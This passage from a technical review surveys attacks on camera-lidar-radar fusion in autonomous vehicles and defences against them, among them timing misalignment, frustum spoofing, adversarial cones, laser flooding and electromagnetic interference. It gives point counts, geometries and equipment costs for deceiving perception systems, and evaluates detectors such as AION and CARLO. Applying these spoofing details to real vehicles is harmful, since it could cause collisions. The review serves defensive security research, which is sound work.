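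These are individual cases, and the paper does not report how often the attack succeeded. The simulated vehicle had three lidars but only a traffic-light camera, so the runs show the harm of old lidar data but do not test whether a camera would have exposed it. Nobody has tried the attack on a real vehicle, and Shahriar and colleagues note that irregular delays in real networks could make its timing less precise.

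Signed timestamps and numbered messages would remove some of these weaknesses before the system compares sensors. A signature would not be enough if the attacker controlled the sensor's computer or the clock it gets the time from.

### Learning what matching data look like

A learned detector can compare camera and lidar data without a list of objects. One network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for a lidar scan. The networks learn to produce similar embeddings for an image and a scan from the same moment, and different embeddings when they come from different moments. After training, low similarity suggests that an image and a scan do not belong together. Because training uses only attack-free recordings, the designer does not have to predict what an attack will look like.

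In the DejaVu paper, Shahriar and colleagues compared each of the last three images with each of the last three lidar scans, which gave nine similarity values. They used a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns the boundary around normal examples, to classify the nine values as normal or abnormal. They trained it on the first half of their attack-free test data and tested it on the second half with attacks added.

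The reported AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the clock error was constant, the AUROC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. When the error varied at random, it fell to 0.92 on KITTI and 0.88 on nuScenes, because some of the data stayed aligned by chance.

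Their dedicated detector is AION. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, change the training to allow for the fact that a street looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and scan $j$, which is at most 1. Training minimises

$$\sum_i (S_{ii} - 1)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \max(0, S_{ij})^2 \tanh\!\left(\frac{|i-j|}{c}\right).$$

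The first sum pulls matching pairs together. The second pushes other pairs apart, more strongly the farther apart they are in time, and the constant $c$ sets how quickly this penalty grows.

When the vehicle is driving, AION puts the similarities between three images and three scans in a grid. It then uses dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may run at different speeds, to find the path between opposite corners that has the highest total similarity. A low total gives a high anomaly score. In an idealised example with consecutive frames, matching readings have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. Without an attack, the path follows the three matching pairs and the total is 3. If the camera is one frame late, only two matches remain and the best total is 2.

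### How well AION detected delays

Shahriar and colleagues tested AION on seven kinds of timing fault: a frozen stream, frames in reverse order, frames replaced with random older ones, jitter, short bursts of freezing, a growing delay, and the kind of delay a busy processor causes. Each fault lasted 10 frames out of every 25.

They also measured detection when the threshold was set so that fewer than 1% of honest windows would cause an alarm. The ranges cover the different attacks:

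| Attack | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, nuScenes | Detection rate, KITTI | Detection rate, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, all seven | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 3 to 71% | 25 to 49% |
| Lidar only, all seven | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 23 to 60% | 29 to 49% |
| Both sensors frozen | 0.13 | 0.10 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Both sensors reversed | 0.52 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.9% |
| Both sensors, other five | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 27 to 64% | 29 to 42% |

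The AUROC figures look much better than the detection rates because they average over all thresholds, including ones that would cause far too many alarms for driving. Even the 1% limit allows up to 360 false alarms an hour at ten windows a second. A long attack gives AION several chances to detect it, but successive windows are not independent. If they were, and AION caught 40% of them, it would flag at least one of three successive windows 78% of the time. Shahriar and colleagues also point out that some parts of an attack cause only slight misalignment.

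AION's reported results on KITTI are inconsistent as they stand. If it caught every reversed window with under 1% false alarms, its AUROC must be at least 0.99, but the reported value is 0.52. The researchers rescaled each grid of similarities before choosing the threshold, which may explain the difference. They call the detection rates preliminary.

AION adds about 3.3 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary graphics card and processor, which is fast enough for a lidar that turns ten or twenty times a second. It generally did better than two simple alternatives, one that looked for irregular timestamps and one that measured the correlation between camera and lidar features. On the Ethernet testbed, its score rose when the attacker began to change the clock and fell afterwards.

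### When both sensors freeze

Shahriar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.92 for attacks on both sensors, but that average excludes the freezing and reversal attacks. With all seven attacks included, it is about 0.75.

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing and means that AION usually scored the frozen data as more normal than benign data. The published algorithm shows why. When both streams repeat one moment, every image matches every scan, so all nine similarities in the idealised example are 1. The best path can then take a longer route through five cells for a total of 5, compared with 3 for a benign window. Reversing both streams together keeps each image paired with its matching scan, so the result is close to chance.

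Flagging unusually high totals would cause false alarms when a vehicle waits at a red light, because the scene barely changes. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding wheel speed or inertial measurements, which would expose a frozen view while the vehicle is moving. These measurements would not help at a red light, where an attacker could freeze both streams just before a child steps off the pavement. A simpler test for exact repeats might catch that case, because noise makes every genuine image and scan slightly different. The attacker would then have to replay a recorded sequence of genuine frames.

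### New attacks, new cities and attackers who know the detector

AION's training included no attacks, so all seven timing faults were new to it. But these faults changed only the timing of genuine images and scans, and Shahriar and colleagues did not test AION on ghost objects or printed patches. A lidar ghost of 60 points changes a tiny part of a scan, and AION summarises the whole scan in 256 numbers, so good results on delays are little evidence that it would detect such a ghost.

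Shahriar and colleagues interpret the similar results on KITTI and nuScenes as a sign that AION generalises, but they built a separate version for each dataset, with different networks to process the images and scans. The comparison shows that the method works on two sets of sensors, not that a detector trained in Karlsruhe would work in Singapore, or after a manufacturer replaces a 64-beam lidar with a 32-beam one. The threshold has the same weakness, because it comes from attack-free recordings and the 1% limit holds only for driving that resembles them. In the DejaVu paper, they warn that a learned detector may fail in unfamiliar surroundings and against adaptive attacks.

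A learned detector gives an adaptive attacker something definite to optimise. If the attacker knows the network, a printed patch can serve two purposes at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(x) + \lambda\, a(x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the patch $x$ deceives the vehicle, $a$ is the detector's anomaly score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. An attacker who controls only timing has fewer choices, but can still search for delays that cause harm while keeping $a$ below the threshold.

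Neither paper by Shahriar and colleagues includes such a search. The frozen streams come closest, since they defeat AION without any optimisation. Nassi and colleagues did test GhostBusters against attacks designed to mislead its networks, as did Man and colleagues for PercepGuard and Sun and colleagues for sequential view fusion. All three defences rely on one kind of sensor in their basic form, so the results provide little evidence of how well a network that compares camera and lidar would resist such attacks.

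## Experiments in which the attacker keeps the sensors in agreement

Fusion alone stops many attacks that falsify one sensor and ignore the others. Hallyburton and colleagues added lidar ghosts to KITTI recordings without matching them to the camera image, then ran four detectors that use both sensors. Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD generally accepted fewer than 5% of the ghosts, even without a consistency check. EPNet accepted many more, probably because it is unreliable even on unaltered KITTI data, where nearly 40% of its detections are false. To deceive most fusion systems, an attacker therefore has to make the lidar data fit the camera image or falsify both.

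### The frustum attack

The frustum attack spoofs only the lidar. The attacker chooses a real car as the target and places false lidar points nearer or farther away on the line from the vehicle through that car. The camera's box around the target then also encloses the false points, so the two sensors appear to agree. Suppose the target is the broken-down car 30 metres ahead on the city street, and the lidar detector draws its box around false points at 40 metres. The overlap with the camera's box is about $(30/40)^2$, or 0.56, which passes a threshold of 0.5, and the vehicle plans to stop 10 metres too late.

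The attacker needs to know roughly where the target is, but nothing about the vehicle's software. The points need little precision. Hallyburton and colleagues found that scattering them at random, with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres sideways, 20 vertically and 10 in depth, worked almost as well as copying the points of a half-hidden car. In one example, the target was 25 metres away and returned 238 points. Twenty random points 7 metres behind it made Frustum PointNet report the car at the false position and miss it at the true one, because that network looks for exactly one object in each camera box. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a translation outcome.

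They attacked eight perception models, which use the sensors in different ways:

| Model | Sensors | How the model combines them |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR | Lidar | No fusion |
| Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | Camera and lidar | The camera's boxes select which lidar points to search |
| AVOD, EPNet | Camera and lidar | One network merges image and lidar features |
| Baidu Apollo | Camera and lidar | Separate detectors, with results merged during tracking |

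They tested Apollo only in a simulated drive. For each of the other seven models, they took every car in KITTI's validation recordings that the model detected without an attack, and added 2 to 200 false points between 10 metres in front of the car and 30 metres behind it. This produced more than 75 million simulated attacks, about 11 million per model.

A target counts as attackable if at least one combination of point number and distance succeeds. Between 15 and 40 metres, almost every target was attackable on all seven models, meaning that the model reported a false object near the added points. Hiding the target was harder, but at 35 metres a well-chosen distance hid about half of the cars from every model except EPNet. The minimum number of points needed to produce a false object averaged below 20 for nearly all the models, and using more than 60 brought little further gain.

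These figures overstate what a single attempt would achieve, because an attacker on the road cannot try thousands of combinations on one scene and keep the best. The success rate rose with the target's distance and was low when the false points lay close to the target, because the detector then merged the two into one object.

A plain box-matching rule, which Hallyburton and colleagues did not run, would have caught some of the successful attacks. With an overlap threshold of 0.5 and a target 25 metres away, a false car of the same size passes only if it is between about 18 and 35 metres away. The experiment placed points as far out as 55 metres. For a target at 50 metres, the false car passes between about 35 and 71 metres. The rule is therefore weakest at long range, where the detectors are also easiest to deceive.

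### The attack against CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and sequential view fusion

Hallyburton and colleagues repeated a sample of the attacks with each lidar defence in place. They used 10, 60, 100 or 200 points, placed 5, 9, 12 or 16 metres behind the target, for a total of nearly 25,000 attacks per defence. The second and third columns below give the share of attacks that still succeeded:

| Model | Passed CARLO | Passed Shadow-Catcher | Real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected |
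|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

CARLO also let through 99.9% of the attacks on PointRCNN and 92.3% of those on PIXOR. After PointPillars was retrained with sequential view fusion, 90.3% of the attacks still succeeded.

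CARLO fails because hardly any beams cross a false car that stands behind a real one. In the example with the target at 25 metres, about 238 echoes come from in front of the false car, 20 from inside it and almost none from behind it, so the penetration ratio is close to zero, as it is for a real car. Sequential view fusion has a similar weakness, because in the front view the false points appear next to a solid object that could be hiding the rest of a second car.

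Shadow-Catcher flagged real objects more often than false ones, so it did more harm than good. On Frustum PointNet, it rejected 96.9% of the real objects but only 42.2% of the false ones. The attack may be partly responsible, because it places points in the target's own shadow, as an invalidation attack does. Hallyburton and colleagues do not report separate results for Shadow-Catcher's second stage, which Hau and colleagues designed to counter such points.

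All the attacks in this test placed the ghost behind the target, which can make the vehicle brake too late. A ghost that makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily has to be in front of the target, where CARLO should do better. If 60 false points replace 60 of the target's 238 echoes, the other 178 beams still pass through the ghost and reach the target. The penetration ratio is then at least 0.75, which suggests a ghost. With 200 false points, only 38 of those beams get through and the ratio could fall to 0.16. Whether a frustum attack in front of the target gets past CARLO therefore depends on how many points the attacker can inject, and the experiment did not measure this.

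Liu and Park's consistency check, LIFE, compares camera and lidar directly. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it, but argue that it would miss the attack because it matches boxes in the flat image, where the false points fit. LIFE also tests selected image features against lidar points, but they expect it to select too few features to include the false points. They add that Liu and Park listed false points behind or very near real objects as a common cause of failure. According to the project page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack appears able to pass LIFE.

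However, LIFE uses stereo cameras, which measure distance. With the camera pair from the earlier disparity example, the disparities of a car at 25 metres and a ghost at 32 metres differ by 3.4 pixels, just over a tolerance of 3. At 50 and 57 metres, the difference is only 1 pixel. A stereo check might therefore detect the attack at short range and miss it at long range, but an experiment would be needed to show how often.

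Hallyburton and colleagues conclude that none of the existing defences is suitable and leave new ones to later work.

### From single frames to driving decisions

One false detection seldom changes what a vehicle does, so Hallyburton and colleagues also attacked a tracker. The tracker was a Kalman filter that estimated position, velocity and acceleration from five Frustum PointNet detections a second and used a gate to discard outliers. In a simulated attack at an intersection, the target was stationary and 35 metres from the vehicle. Over two seconds, the attacker placed ten clusters of 65 points behind the target, spaced so that a car seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle. Frustum PointNet detected eight of the clusters, and the gate accepted all eight. The tracker then predicted a collision in just over one second.

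Checking whether the false car's motion was plausible might have caught this attack. If the car started from rest and stayed behind the target for those two seconds, it would have needed an acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than tyres allow. Its predicted path also ran straight through the target. But Frustum PointNet had replaced the target with the false car in its list of objects, so a check that uses only this list would not detect that the target was in the way.

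In the other case, the vehicle was following a car on a motorway at 25 metres per second. The attacker placed 60 points behind the car and moved them farther back over five detections, or one second. The track then showed the car pulling away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up even though the real distance had not changed.

Hallyburton and colleagues used a driving simulator to test Baidu Apollo with false points in front of the target. Apollo detected a new object close ahead, braked hard and stopped in its lane. The test covered a single scene and was not fully interactive. They recorded the simulated sensor data, added the false points, ran Apollo on the result and replayed its commands in the simulator. They also wanted to test points behind the target, but Apollo could barely take evasive action even when a real car drove straight at it.

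### False signals in both sensors

*Cross-Modal Phantom*, by Khan and Hasan, describes an attack that needs no real object and could make a vehicle detect one on an empty road. An infrared laser would project a pattern that the camera's network detects as a pedestrian or car, while a second device would add lidar points in the matching place. Khan and Hasan built neither device and instead used software to paste a picture into the image and a cluster of points into the scan, at positions that correspond under the sensors' calibration.

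The experiment used 400 KITTI scenes, with a false car in 200 and a false pedestrian in the other 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attempt succeeded if the model reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. The model accepted 176 cars and 166 pedestrians, or 85.5% of the 400 false objects. The median confidence of the accepted pedestrians was 0.56, and a threshold of 0.6 would have rejected more than half of them.

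The experiment does not establish that the picture had any effect. Hallyburton and colleagues list the model, PointPillars, as a lidar-only detector, and a survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan also describes it as using only laser data. *Cross-Modal Phantom* presents it as the last stage of an early-fusion system that attaches image features to each lidar point before detection. Such a system can exist, but its detector has to be trained on points that carry these features. The paper does not name a network that extracts them or describe any such training, and it reports results from "a pre-trained PointPillars model". If that was the standard version, the output would have been the same with any picture or with none.

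Khan and Hasan do not report testing the points without the picture or the picture without the points, so their results do not separate the two effects. Their before-and-after illustration shows PointPillars detecting a false pedestrian once they have added the points. The 85.5% is therefore best read as a success rate for pasted lidar points. Sun and colleagues measured a similar rate, more than 80%, on the same detector without changing the image, though at shorter range.

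The 85.5% may also be high for other reasons. Khan and Hasan took the false objects from KITTI's training scenes, and the pre-trained detector had probably been trained on the same objects. They also set no limit on the number of points in a false object. They report no detection rate for real cars and pedestrians under the same conditions, so the 85.5% has no baseline.

They tested no consistency detector either. A rule that matches camera and lidar boxes would not flag the attack, because the software placed the picture exactly where the points project. This follows from the undetectability argument without an experiment. However, the lidar data contain a contradiction that a check could have found. By the paper's formula, the altered scan consists of all the real points plus the false ones, so echoes from the road remain behind the false object. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check for this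 kind of evidence, though both are weak at 20 to 40 metres.

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, did run each half of a joint attack separately. They digitally placed an object about a metre wide on the roofs of cars in KITTI and optimised its shape and colours so that detectors would miss the cars. The figures give the share of previously detected cars that each model then missed:

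| What they optimised | Frustum PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain grey sphere) | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Shape, lidar only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Colours, image only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

On EPNet, the lidar part of the attack achieved almost nothing alone but added about 15 percentage points to the image attack's success rate. The image attack alone defeated fusion nearly half the time, so an attacker may not need to falsify the lidar. However, a car counted as missed if the reported box overlapped the true one by 70% or less. Frustum PointNet, which always reports one car per camera box, often still reported a badly placed car.

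### Objects that every sensor misses

A check that compares the lists of objects detected by camera and lidar finds no conflict when both miss the same object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, built such an object by changing the shape of a traffic cone, which alters both its lidar echoes and its appearance in the image. Software adjusted the shape until the fusion algorithms in Apollo and Autoware.AI no longer detected the cone. Across three types of object and 100 KITTI scenes for each, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extended the idea to radar. They hid a car with pieces of cardboard that drones could hold near it, each covered with metal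 foil and a coloured patch. The patch misleads the camera's network, the cardboard adds or blocks lidar points, and the tilted foil reflects radar waves away from the vehicle, so that the car's echo falls below the radar's detection threshold. In tests with a real vehicle, two small pieces were enough to keep the car hidden from all three sensors.

### What each attacker must know and control

| Attack | Sensors deceived | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
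|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum attack (Hallyburton and colleagues) | Lidar | The rough position of a real object | A laser aimed at the lidar, with adjustable timing |
| Matched false signals (*Cross-Modal Phantom*) | Camera and lidar | The relative position of the two sensors | An infrared projector and a lidar spoofer, synchronised |
| Shaped cone (Cao and colleagues) | Camera and lidar | The full fusion algorithm | One object on the road |
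| Foil-covered cardboard (Zhu and colleagues) | Camera, lidar and radar | The full fusion system | The position and angle of each piece |

Attackers need demanding equipment unless they have inside knowledge of the vehicle's software, in which case an object can be enough. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker could get this knowledge by buying or renting a vehicle and reverse engineering it, or by choosing one that runs open-source software. Exact knowledge may not be necessary, because objects they optimised against one fusion algorithm deceived others about 75% of the time.

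Both teams chose a single object because separate attacks on each sensor are hard to synchronise. Zhu and colleagues call it "almost mission impossible" to time three such attacks and sustain them long enough to deceive fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan put the timing tolerance for camera and lidar at about 10 to 50 milliseconds. On a straight road, even a delay of 50 milliseconds has little effect, because a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 0.7 metres in that time, mostly along the line of sight, and the image hardly changes. In a bend where the vehicle turns 20 degrees a second, the same delay shifts a false pedestrian 30 metres away sideways by about half a metre. That is almost a full body width, so the camera and lidar boxes barely overlap.

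The frustum attack avoids this problem because it falsifies only one sensor, but the laser has to be almost in line with the target and the vehicle, for example on the target itself, on a taller vehicle in the same lane or on a bridge. Hallyburton and colleagues produced the false lidar points with a real laser, but only with the laser and the attacked lidar standing still.

### Checks not yet tested against coordinated attackers

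Little research covers attackers who keep the sensors in agreement. Of the 48 studies of perception attacks in Khan, Islam and Hasan's survey, seven cover attacks on fusion systems, and only a few studies describe coordinated attacks on several sensors at once.

Man and colleagues' experiment with PercepGuard comes closest to testing a consistency check against an attacker who keeps the sensors in agreement, since the attacker could control the camera, lidar and wheel-speed sensor together. But it covered only cars disguised as people, not false cars.

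The experiments with 3D-TC2 and ADoPT used fake objects that had no matching camera image and did not approach gradually. A frustum attack is difficult for both methods because it places the false car behind a real one, where a check over time has to accept newly appearing objects. Shahriar and colleagues tested AION only on timing faults, and PhyScout is not designed to handle an attacker who falsifies the image.

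One kind of check that might work against the frustum attack looks for points that no detected object explains, as Hau, Demetriou and Lupu's shadow search does. When 20 false points draw the detector's box away from a car with 238 real points, most of the real points are left without a box. The attacker would have to erase them too, which takes about as many false points as the car has real ones. The same search might find Cao and colleagues' cone, which still reflects laser light even though the networks do not recognise it.

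The other kind uses radar, which none of the eight models in the frustum experiments included. Radar would still measure the target at 25 metres while the lidar detector reports a car at 32 metres, a difference far larger than ordinary range error. The attacker would have to falsify the radar data as well, or weaken the target's radar echo with something like Zhu and colleagues' foil.

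## Laboratory and road tests with real spoofing hardware

In most dataset studies, researchers simulate the attack by pasting false points into a recording. On a street, an attacker has to hit a small sensor with laser light at the right moments, scan after scan, while the vehicle approaches. Tests with real lasers show that an attacker can place far more than 200 false points on one widely used older lidar. Creating a convincing false object is much harder on newer lidars, but attackers can still erase a real one.

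### The point budget since 2015

Petit and colleagues showed in 2015 that they could pick up a lidar's pulses and send them back. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that this produced at least 200 false points, but only in the direction of the attacker's device and farther from the lidar than the device. In 2017, Shin and colleagues predicted when the lidar would fire, which let them place points closer to the lidar than their device, but they produced only about ten.

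In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) raised the number of spoofed points to about 100, within 8 degrees. About 60 of these appeared reliably. They first tested such points on Baidu's Apollo software from 100 directions and in 100 random shapes, and Apollo never detected an obstacle. They then searched for arrangements that would fool Apollo's neural network. Optimisation alone succeeded in 30% of attempts, and adding a search from many starting points raised this to about 75%. They recorded the laser's effect indoors and added it to road recordings, so they did not attack a moving vehicle.

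Sun and colleagues later injected 200 points, the number that CARLO and Shadow-Catcher assume. The next increases came mostly from better lenses and electronics. *Navigating Threats* describes PLA-LiDAR, an attack that injects thousands of points. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000, across more than 80 degrees. An earlier team had found that daylight and distance greatly reduced the number of points. Sato and colleagues saw no such loss over 10 metres and suspect that the earlier team had adjusted its beam badly.

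The number of injected points falls again when the target moves. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and injected at most about 1,000 points.

| Attack | Points affected | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | about 10 | stationary, 5 metres |
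| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | about 100, of which 60 reliable | stationary, indoors |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | up to 200 | stationary, 5 metres |
| *You Can't See Me*, 2022 | about 4,000 (removed) | up to 10 metres, target at up to 5 km/h |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | over 6,000 | stationary, up to 10 metres |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | about 1,000 | target at 60 km/h |

### What the older checks assumed

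For a free-space check, the share of beams the attacker controls matters more than the number of spoofed points. In the stationary indoor tests, the attackers controlled 93 to 99% of the beams within the affected angle. CARLO looks for beams that pass through a ghost, and almost none would in this case. A dense ghost also casts its own shadow, so Shadow-Catcher would have little to detect. The attacker can now match the roughly 2,000 points of a real car just ahead, and no longer needs a detector that accepts sparse clusters as cars. Sato and colleagues conclude that defences that assume a weak spoofer may fail.

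However, the figure of 6,000 points was measured on one model, the 16-beam VLP-16 that nearly all earlier studies had used. On the moving car, which carried a 32-beam lidar, an average of 1,016 spoofed points appeared across 10.4 degrees when the ghost was 20 to 30 metres away. In the laboratory, the same model had about 160 beams per degree, or about 1,660 across 10.4 degrees. By this rough estimate the attackers controlled 61% of the beams, and a free-space check could still have used many of the others. At 50 to 60 metres, only 248 spoofed points appeared, across 3 degrees.

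Real equipment also places points less exactly than software does. Sato and colleagues measured an error of about 10 centimetres between points in one scan, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan. If these jumps are independent, a ghost's apparent speed between two scans a tenth of a second apart is wrong by about 5 metres per second. A tracker may smooth out this error, but a check on motion could use it as evidence of an attack. Experiments that paste ghosts into recordings without such jumps lack this evidence.

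### Lidars that vary their pulses

An attacker has to know when the lidar will fire in order to choose where a false point appears. Many newer lidars vary this timing at random, originally to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another. An unpredictable shift of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point 1.5 metres along its beam, so the false points no longer form the shape of an object.

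Other lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which means they code their pulses. The Hesai XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement and accept only echoes with the right interval between them. Some older models happen to resist precise spoofing. The 32-beam lidar above fires two beams at once, so an attacker's pulse gives both false points the same distance. This prevents most false shapes but has little effect on a fake flat wall.

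Sato and colleagues measured how many points they could inject into seven lidars, then simulated what detectors would make of the results. They counted a ghost as accepted if any detected box overlapped its intended position. These are some of the results for the detector PointPillars, trained on two different datasets:

| Lidar | Protection | False points in hardware test | Timing error, as distance | Ghosts accepted, KITTI training | Ghosts accepted, nuScenes training |
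|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | none | 100% | 100% |
| Helios 5515 | random timing | 3,203 | 1.5 m (standard deviation) | 2% | 100% |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | up to 45 m | 39% | 100% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | up to 58 m | 47% | 100% |

The figure of 28 for the Ouster is little evidence of its security, because the team had no laser of the right wavelength. The last two columns show that protection in the lidar can depend entirely on the detector that processes its data. The version trained on nuScenes still reported a vehicle when only 10 of its points remained, so scattered points were often enough for a detection.

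Pulse coding on the XT32 lidar let through only 113 random spoofed points. But if those points come from a well-shaped fake object, about 100 of them deceive a detector almost as often as the full set, with the average success rate falling by only 3%. Lidar makers cannot simply add more pulses to the code, because the extra laser power could harm people's eyes.

Random timing also protects a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts this estimate by injecting false lidar points, which requires the attacker to know the scan pattern. The paper also proposes a cross-modal check that compares lidar data with inertial sensor data. The check suppressed sudden position errors, but its settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

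### Erasing real objects

The physical removal attack in *You Can't See Me* moves an object's echoes so close to the lidar that the sensor discards them as unreliable. The paper proposes two checks. One searches for shadows that no detected object could have cast and raises an alarm if they fill more than about 15 cubic metres. The other looks for a gap of more than 1 degree (about half a metre at 30 metres) in the directions from which echoes return. The gap check is simpler and faster, but it detects only attacks that leave a gap, so it misses ghost objects.

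That attack depends on predicting the lidar's timing, so it fails on newer lidars. Sato and colleagues replaced it with a flood of pulses that needs no prediction. Some of the pulses arrive during every measurement, which moves the real points to random distances. On the Livox Horizon this removed about 19,000 points. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than 10 seconds. Coded pulses gave much better protection, with only 113 points lost on the XT32.

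In the 2025 study, a stronger version of the flood overcame the coding too. It removed 96% of the points in the attacked area on the XT32 and all of them on the AT128, another coded lidar. Over 15 seconds, a real car 12 metres from the XT32 went undetected 98% of the time. The attacker needs some knowledge of when the lidar scans the target, but much less than in earlier ghost attacks.

A flooded area is conspicuous because it contains random points instead of a scene. The gap check might miss it because the area is not empty, but Sato and colleagues expect a test for randomness to catch it easily. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the same kind of attack, also covers detection. Once the vehicle knows that the lidar is blind in one direction, it still needs the camera or radar to find out what is there. Zhang and colleagues trace how a removal attack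 can end in a collision when fusion relies mainly on the lidar.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes a method for recovering data lost to jamming. It explains that a jammed point cloud is nearly random noise, with too little structure left to rebuild the scene, so the method uses the full light signal that the sensor receives. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip that picks random parameters for every shot. Its design assumes an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters.

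### Attacks on a moving car

For the 2025 road tests, Sato and colleagues put their equipment beside a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the equipment and 2 metres from the lane. A car with a lidar on its roof approached from 110 metres away at 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, with four runs at each speed. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector found the pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour, counting every successful attack as a missed pedestrian.

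| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 m | 100% | 15% | 50% | 28% |
| 20 to 30 m | 100% | 4% | 49% | 50% |
| 30 to 40 m | 100% | 0% | 53% | 13% |
| 40 to 50 m | 89% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 50 to 60 m | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The attack on the Livox Horizon is dangerous at this speed because the car needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before braking starts. The reported success rates overstate the result for the AT128, whose pulses are coded, because between 20 and 30 metres the detector found the pedestrian equally often with and without the attack. Sato and colleagues explain that their equipment sometimes failed to pick up light from the lidar when the car was far away, and the attack then paused for that scan.

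They also attacked a small automated vehicle running the open-source software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the inflatable at 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, it was travelling at 15 kilometres per hour when it stopped for a false wall, and it remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted. These tests show that real spoofing hardware can change how a vehicle drives, but they provide no evidence about camera–lidar checks, because the vehicle detected obstacles with its lidar.

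The equipment cost about $2,300 to build, plus roughly $11,000 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. The team saw no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads, though commercial robotaxis may have defences. In *WARNING* (2022), a Duke University news article on the frustum attack, study co-author Miroslav Pajic thought it unlikely that anyone would set up lasers to attack ordinary cars. He was more worried about military vehicles and about hackers who could create false points without a laser.

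### Interference with the lidar's electronics

An attacker can also manipulate a lidar without using light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference attacks on five commercial lidars. The interference affected the circuits that receive the laser echoes, the sensors that monitor the lidar's own condition, and the parts that steer the beam. It could disturb, add or remove points, or switch the lidar off. The researchers also ran feasibility tests in moving scenarios.

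Coded pulses let a lidar recognise its own light, but they do not help when interference acts on the beam steering or the monitoring sensors. Comparison with a camera does not depend on how the false data entered the lidar. It therefore remains useful in these cases, unless the interference is strong enough to affect the camera's electronics too.

### Radar echoes with matching speed

A radar check that compares an object's Doppler speed with its change in range detects a false echo only if the attacker fails to make the two match. To imitate a parked car ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the attacker has to shorten the echo's delay by 93 nanoseconds every second. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for automotive radar, the attacker also has to shift the echo's frequency by about 7.1 kilohertz.

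If a simple repeater on the roadside ahead returned the radar's own wave after a fixed delay, the radar would detect a stationary object some distance beyond the device. The object's range would fall at the right rate and the frequency shift would match it without any adjustment, because the vehicle really is approaching the repeater. To make the false object appear to move, the attacker has to control delay and frequency together, and an error of 1 kilohertz changes the apparent speed by about 1.9 metres per second.

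This follows from how radar works, not from a road test. Sato and colleagues cite earlier research that found weaknesses in automotive radars, but they attacked only lidars in their own experiments. Even a perfect radar ghost would conflict with an unaltered camera image and lidar scan.

### Stereo depth as a reference

In the Duke article, Pajic proposed stereo cameras as protection against the frustum attack. His colleague Spencer Hallyburton said they were "more likely to be a reliable consistency check", but that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding when stereo and lidar agree, or what to do when they don't. Covering the whole vehicle would also require several pairs of cameras.

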